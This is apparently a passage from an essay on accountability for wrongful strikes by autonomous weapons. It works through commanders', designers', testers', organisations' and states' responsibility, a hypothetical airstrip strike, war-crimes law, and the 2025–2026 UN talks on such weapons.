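It is reasonable to look first to the commander, who chose the place, the time and the targets, and could have decided not to use the weapon. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes Australian military doctrine, under which a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability together. If she knows that a weapon is partly unpredictable, she also knowingly takes a risk when she launches it.

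But most of what determines the weapon's behaviour happened before she received it. Marijan (2025) asks in *Through a Glass, Darkly* how much an operator must understand about an AI system to be clearly accountable for what it does, and notes the lack of clear guidelines. If armies require very little understanding, commanders may have to answer for things they could not foresee.

In 2015 the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed letting a senior person agree in advance to accept responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does, even if that person has no other connection to a particular strike. Britain's duty holders come close to this, although they accept only risks they have assessed. Such an agreement can settle who resigns, who faces the families and who accepts a penalty, but volunteering does not make someone guilty of a death they had no way to prevent.

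The more modest claim that the commander answers for the choices she really had avoids this objection. If she ignored a limit in the manual or kept using the weapon after hearing of a wrongful attack, she cannot blame the software. If she did neither, investigators have to look at what happened before the weapon reached her.

### Designers and the tolerated error rate

Simpson and Müller consider the standard that the weapon had to meet, starting with the example of a bridge. An engineer must build it to a required strength, an inspector must check it, and drivers must respect the weight limit. If a seven-ton truck brings down a bridge meant for five tons, the driver is to blame. If the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if a flood expected once in 300 years destroys the bridge, nobody may be to blame, because the money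 for a stronger bridge was better spent elsewhere.

Simpson and Müller call the reliability a system must achieve its tolerance level. For an autonomous weapon, this includes a limit on how often it attacks non-combatants. Public authorities must regulate the weapon, engineers must build it to the required level, and commanders must use it only in the conditions the level assumes. Anyone who fails in one of these duties is to blame for the deaths that result. But if the level allows for some mistakes, such as one attack on a non-combatant for every 100 on combatants, nobody is to blame for those. Simpson and Müller accept this gap in blame.

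They justify it by comparing risks. An army may use autonomous weapons only if a non-combatant's risk of unjust death is lower than it would be with an all-human force, and as low as technology allows. Non-combatants on the other side never agreed to either risk, but they have reason to prefer the smaller one. Similarly, villagers in a valley that floods may be safer below a dam, even though the dam could burst.

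This condition concerns a force's operations as a whole, so a lower error rate may not satisfy it. Suppose an all-human force carries out 1,000 strikes and 2 percent hit the wrong people, for a total of 20 wrongful strikes. If autonomous weapons halve the error rate to 1 percent but let the force carry out 5,000 strikes, the total rises to 50. Testers would report that the weapons were twice as accurate, even though people on the ground faced two and a half times as many wrongful strikes.

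Simpson and Müller can argue that officials cannot make deaths blameless just by setting a low legal standard, because the tolerance level is what morality requires, whatever the regulations say. On this argument, officials who set the standard below that level would themselves be to blame. Telling a tolerated death from a culpable one is harder. Simpson and Müller give the example of Mefloquine, a malaria drug that gives some patients hallucinations. Judging whether the drug causes them too often requires figures for many patients, not just one patient's case.

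The same is true of the radar-hunting munition. If it performs at a tolerated rate of one wrongful attack in 1,000 uses, the chance of at least one in 200 uses is about 18 percent (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). If the true rate is five times the tolerated one, the chance is 63 percent. A single wrongful attack is therefore weak evidence that anybody failed in their duty, and investigators have to look for any failure in the records of how people built, tested and used the munition.

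A drug's maker may owe compensation to a patient harmed by the drug, even if it was right to sell it. By the same reasoning, an army may owe compensation for deaths caused by its autonomous weapons, even if nobody is at fault.

### Five careful people and one wrongful strike

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. A hypothetical case shows how the problem can arise with the munition even when everyone follows the rules.

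A data team records radar signals for the contractor. Its instructions let it leave out types that make up no more than 5 percent of civilian radars, and it leaves out a mobile airfield radar that makes up 1.4 percent. The contractor's software has to leave at least 98 percent of civilian radars alone. The software recognises every type in the recordings, which together make up 98.6 percent of civilian radars, so it meets the specification even though, unknown to anyone, it always mistakes the mobile radar for a military one.

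The tester flies 299 passes without a wrongful attack. Her approved plan lets her use the common types of radar, because the range has no mobile radar. The approving official knows that the tests did not cover every type, so he forbids using the munition within twenty kilometres of any airport on the military map. Crews may use maps up to 90 days old. The commander checks a map that is 60 days old, sees no airport and launches. Three weeks earlier, an aid organisation had opened an airstrip there with a mobile radar. The munition destroys the radar and kills six people.

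| | What they owed beforehand | What would make them blameworthy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Data team | Recordings of at least 95 percent of civilian radars, and a list of missing types | Leaving the mobile radar off the list |
| Contractor | Software that meets the specification | Concealing the list from the air force |
| Tester | The trials in the plan, and a clear statement of what they left out | Reporting that she had tested all civilian radars |
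| Approving official | Limits that deal with the gaps in the tests | Ignoring a warning that the map misses mobile radars |
| Commander | A check of the map and of newer reports | Launching after hearing about the airstrip |

Suppose that each of them did their job and none did anything in the right-hand column. The strike still was not bad luck like the flood that destroyed the bridge. The official relied on the map to make up for the missing tests, but an old map is likely to miss a mobile radar. Anyone who had compared the data team's list with the rule about maps could have noticed this.

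Nobody had the job of making that comparison, so the best candidates for blame are the people who divided up the work, if they could have foreseen the need for it. They might have a reasonable excuse after the first strike of this kind, but hardly after a second. If the tester had written a sentence about mobile radars and a staff officer had cut it to shorten the summary, the officer would bear much of the blame, even though he never touched the weapon.

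### Blaming the organisation

If the fault lay in how the air force divided the work, it may make sense to blame the air force itself. Isaac Taylor, in *Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?* (2021), tries to close the responsibility gap by assigning responsibility to groups rather than individuals. This works only if an organisation can make decisions that are not just the decisions of its members.

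The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have shown how this can happen. Suppose three officials may field the munition only if it finds the right radars and if crews can keep it away from airports.

| | Finds the right radars? | Crews can keep it away from airports? | Should the air force field it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second official | Yes | No | No |
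| Third official | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the officials vote on each condition separately, both pass two to one and the munition goes into service, although two of the three officials think it should not. The decision follows from the board's procedure, and no member's opinion fully explains it, so it is reasonable to demand a justification from the board as well as from its members.

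An organisation can admit a failure in its own name, pay the families, and keep to a better procedure after its staff have all changed, which no individual can do. Critics can still object that a court cannot imprison an air force and that taxpayers would pay any fine. They can also object that the people inside might escape blame, but investigators can blame the organisation without excusing a tester who lied. Taylor's approach is harder to apply to the strike on the airstrip, because an air force and its contractor are separate organisations and may have no common procedure for making decisions. A government could deal with this by making the air force answer for everything it puts into service, including what it bought.

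### What a criminal court needs

War crimes law requires a guilty person and sets a high standard for proving what that person was thinking. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, prosecutors normally must prove intent and knowledge. To convict someone of attacking civilians, they must show that the accused meant to attack civilians. Knowing that a result will follow in the ordinary course of events can count as intending it, but knowing that it has a one in 1,000 chance of happening is far from enough. The United States, Russia and Israel are not parties to the statute.

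Other courts have required less. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. The judges held that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes doing so recklessly but not negligently. A reckless person knows of a serious risk and takes it without good reason. A commander might be reckless if she launched the munition beside an airport knowing that it could not recognise civilian radars. None of the five people in the example was reckless, and a court cannot combine their small oversights to find one of them reckless. National law can set a lower standard. In the American armed forces, for instance, neglecting a duty can be an offence.

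This gap in criminal liability also exists without autonomy. In October 2015 an American gunship with a human crew attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 personnel but brought no criminal charges. It said the attack was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. It paid about $6,000 for each person killed. Autonomous weapons could make such cases more common and harder to investigate, but better software alone would not close the gap.

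Command responsibility allows a military commander to be convicted without proof that she intended a crime, but only if her forces committed one. Under the Rome Statute, she is guilty if forces under her effective control commit crimes that she knew or should have known about, and she fails to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Proving that she should have known is much easier than proving intent. But a munition cannot commit a crime because it has no intentions, so the rule does not cover a weapon that fails on its own. It does cover a colonel who learns that her captains are deliberately using munitions to attack civilians and does nothing. Legislators could write a similar offence for commanders who fail to stop a weapon they should have known was unsafe, but they would have to decide what a commander should know.

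### Relying on a favourable test report

Commanders may assume that the weapons their state issues are lawful, but only within the limits set by each weapon's legal review and instructions for use, according to William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026). A commander who moves a weapon from a desert to a city therefore cannot rely on a report about its use in the desert.

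Boothby's rule divides the work sensibly. A captain with an hour to plan a mission cannot repeat years of trials, and trying would leave her less time for the checks only she can make, such as whether an airstrip has just opened.

Boothby is less sure that the testers themselves can rely on good results. If nobody can explain how software reaches its answers, it may have passed its tests for the wrong reasons and may later make a disastrous mistake by the same logic. He notes that investigators can usually understand a human mistake and learn from it, but with AI they may not find out in time what went wrong or who was responsible. He expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree, and suggests that they may need to set thresholds for different uses. A published threshold would also help the commander, who would know what the testers meant by "acceptable".

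Reports from the field can quickly outweigh a favourable test. Suppose the trials leave a commander 95 percent sure that a munition attacks only one in 1,000 of the civilian radars it passes, with a 5 percent chance that it attacks one in 20. A neighbouring unit then reports two wrongful attacks in 20 passes. That result is about 1,000 times more likely at the higher rate, so the chance that the munition has the higher rate rises from 5 to about 98 percent. If she launches it near civilian radars anyway, the test report is no defence. If the unit's reports never reach her, much of the blame moves to whoever failed to pass them on. Something similar happened before the invasion of Iraq, when nobody told some Patriot units in Kuwait about the false missile tracks in Jordan.

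### What a state owes before and after

Milton Regan and Jovana Davidovic argue in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* that a state's responsibility begins before any war. The just war tradition has long had principles for starting and fighting wars, and Regan and Davidovic apply newer ones for preparing for war. A state may arm itself to protect people, but only in ways that make unjust wars and unjust killing less likely. Before it deploys a weapon that uses AI in targeting, it must therefore test the weapon's safety and reliability rigorously and review whether the weapon can comply with international law. It must also avoid alarming other states so much that they rush their own weapons into service untested.

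States have a duty to keep testing an autonomous weapon for as long as it is in use. Regan and Davidovic want states to repeat parts of the testing when a weapon moves to a new environment, to introduce its abilities gradually, and to consider whether a person or another alternative would do the job better. A government can reassure other states by publishing how it tests its weapons, without revealing technical details, and by no longer claiming that AI will give it a decisive advantage.

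On this view, a state can do wrong before anybody dies. If the air force skips trials near airports and sends the munition there anyway, it exposes people to a danger it had no right to impose, even if the munition misses them. Investigators can establish that failure without working out which of five people caused a particular strike. A state under attack, such as Ukraine, could object that it has no time for long trials. Gradual deployment partly answers this objection, and a state that has had years of peace to test its weapons cannot raise it.

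After a wrongful strike, the state is easier to hold legally responsible than any individual. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for its armed forces' breaches of international law and must make full reparation. Additional Protocol I also requires a party that breaks its rules to pay compensation "if the case demands". Nobody has to identify a guilty soldier, because the conduct of the military tester, the official and the commander all counts as the state's. The state therefore cannot avoid responsibility by shifting blame among them.

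Responsibility still requires a breach of the law. The law forbids attacks directed at civilians and requires feasible precautions, but it does not forbid every attack that kills civilians by mistake. If everyone involved took reasonable care, the strike on the airstrip may have been lawful. Families also have few places to bring a claim. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Italian courts had to respect Germany's immunity from lawsuits over crimes by its forces in the Second World War. American courts have shielded weapon makers from claims over combat. The families of those killed on Flight 655 depended on Iran to take up their case.

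The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in *War Torts* (2016) that states should be liable for serious unlawful harm by autonomous weapons even when nobody intended it. International law has a precedent in a 1972 convention, which requires a state to pay for damage its space objects do on the ground, whether or not it was careless. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite broke up over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union agreed to pay three million Canadian dollars. A similar rule for autonomous weapons could cover the six deaths at the airstrip.

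The main worry about such a rule is that a rich state could make the payments and go on being careless. The state could reduce this danger by taking the money from the budget of the programme that built the weapon, which would give the programme's managers a reason to fix the fault. It would also have to keep investigating individuals, because paying a family does not settle whether somebody lied in a test report.

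### Accountability in the UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus. Under their expert group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), states, parties to a conflict and individuals always remain responsible for their decisions about these weapons, because "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". This was always one of the easier points, and an earlier chair had already listed much the same idea as a possible basis for consensus, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*.

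The principle prevents a commander or a government from simply blaming the weapon. It helps less with the airstrip strike, because it covers people's decisions "in accordance with applicable international law", and existing law may not condemn any of the five decisions. The draft's practical measures are more useful. They include testing weapons in realistic simulations, training operators and those in the chain of command, and reducing automation bias. The draft also calls for considering responsibility throughout a weapon's life cycle, which would include the data team and the contractor.

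Some participants in the talks complained that the draft left out earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Of these, traceability matters most for accountability, because investigators cannot tell a tolerated failure from a negligent one if nobody can trace which recordings, software version and settings led to a strike.

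Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, argued in its *Statement on Box V* (March 2026) that meaningful accountability is possible only if humans have meaningful control over weapons. This is persuasive for commanders, because it is unfair to blame them for what they could not influence. It is less persuasive for testers and states, since a tester can answer for a dishonest report, and a state can pay compensation, even if nobody controlled the weapon when it attacked.

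The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to its chair in a United Nations (2026) meeting transcript. The convention's five-yearly review conference met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do next. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups warned that autonomous weapons could erode accountability for violations of the law, and asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

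The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate one immediately.

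Until the talks produce an instrument, accountability for these weapons will depend on existing law and each country's own rules. A binding instrument could help victims without creating new crimes. If it required realistic testing, a state that skipped the tests would break international law before its weapon hurt anyone. A government claiming compensation for its citizens could then cite the missing tests, even if the commander's decision to launch was lawful.
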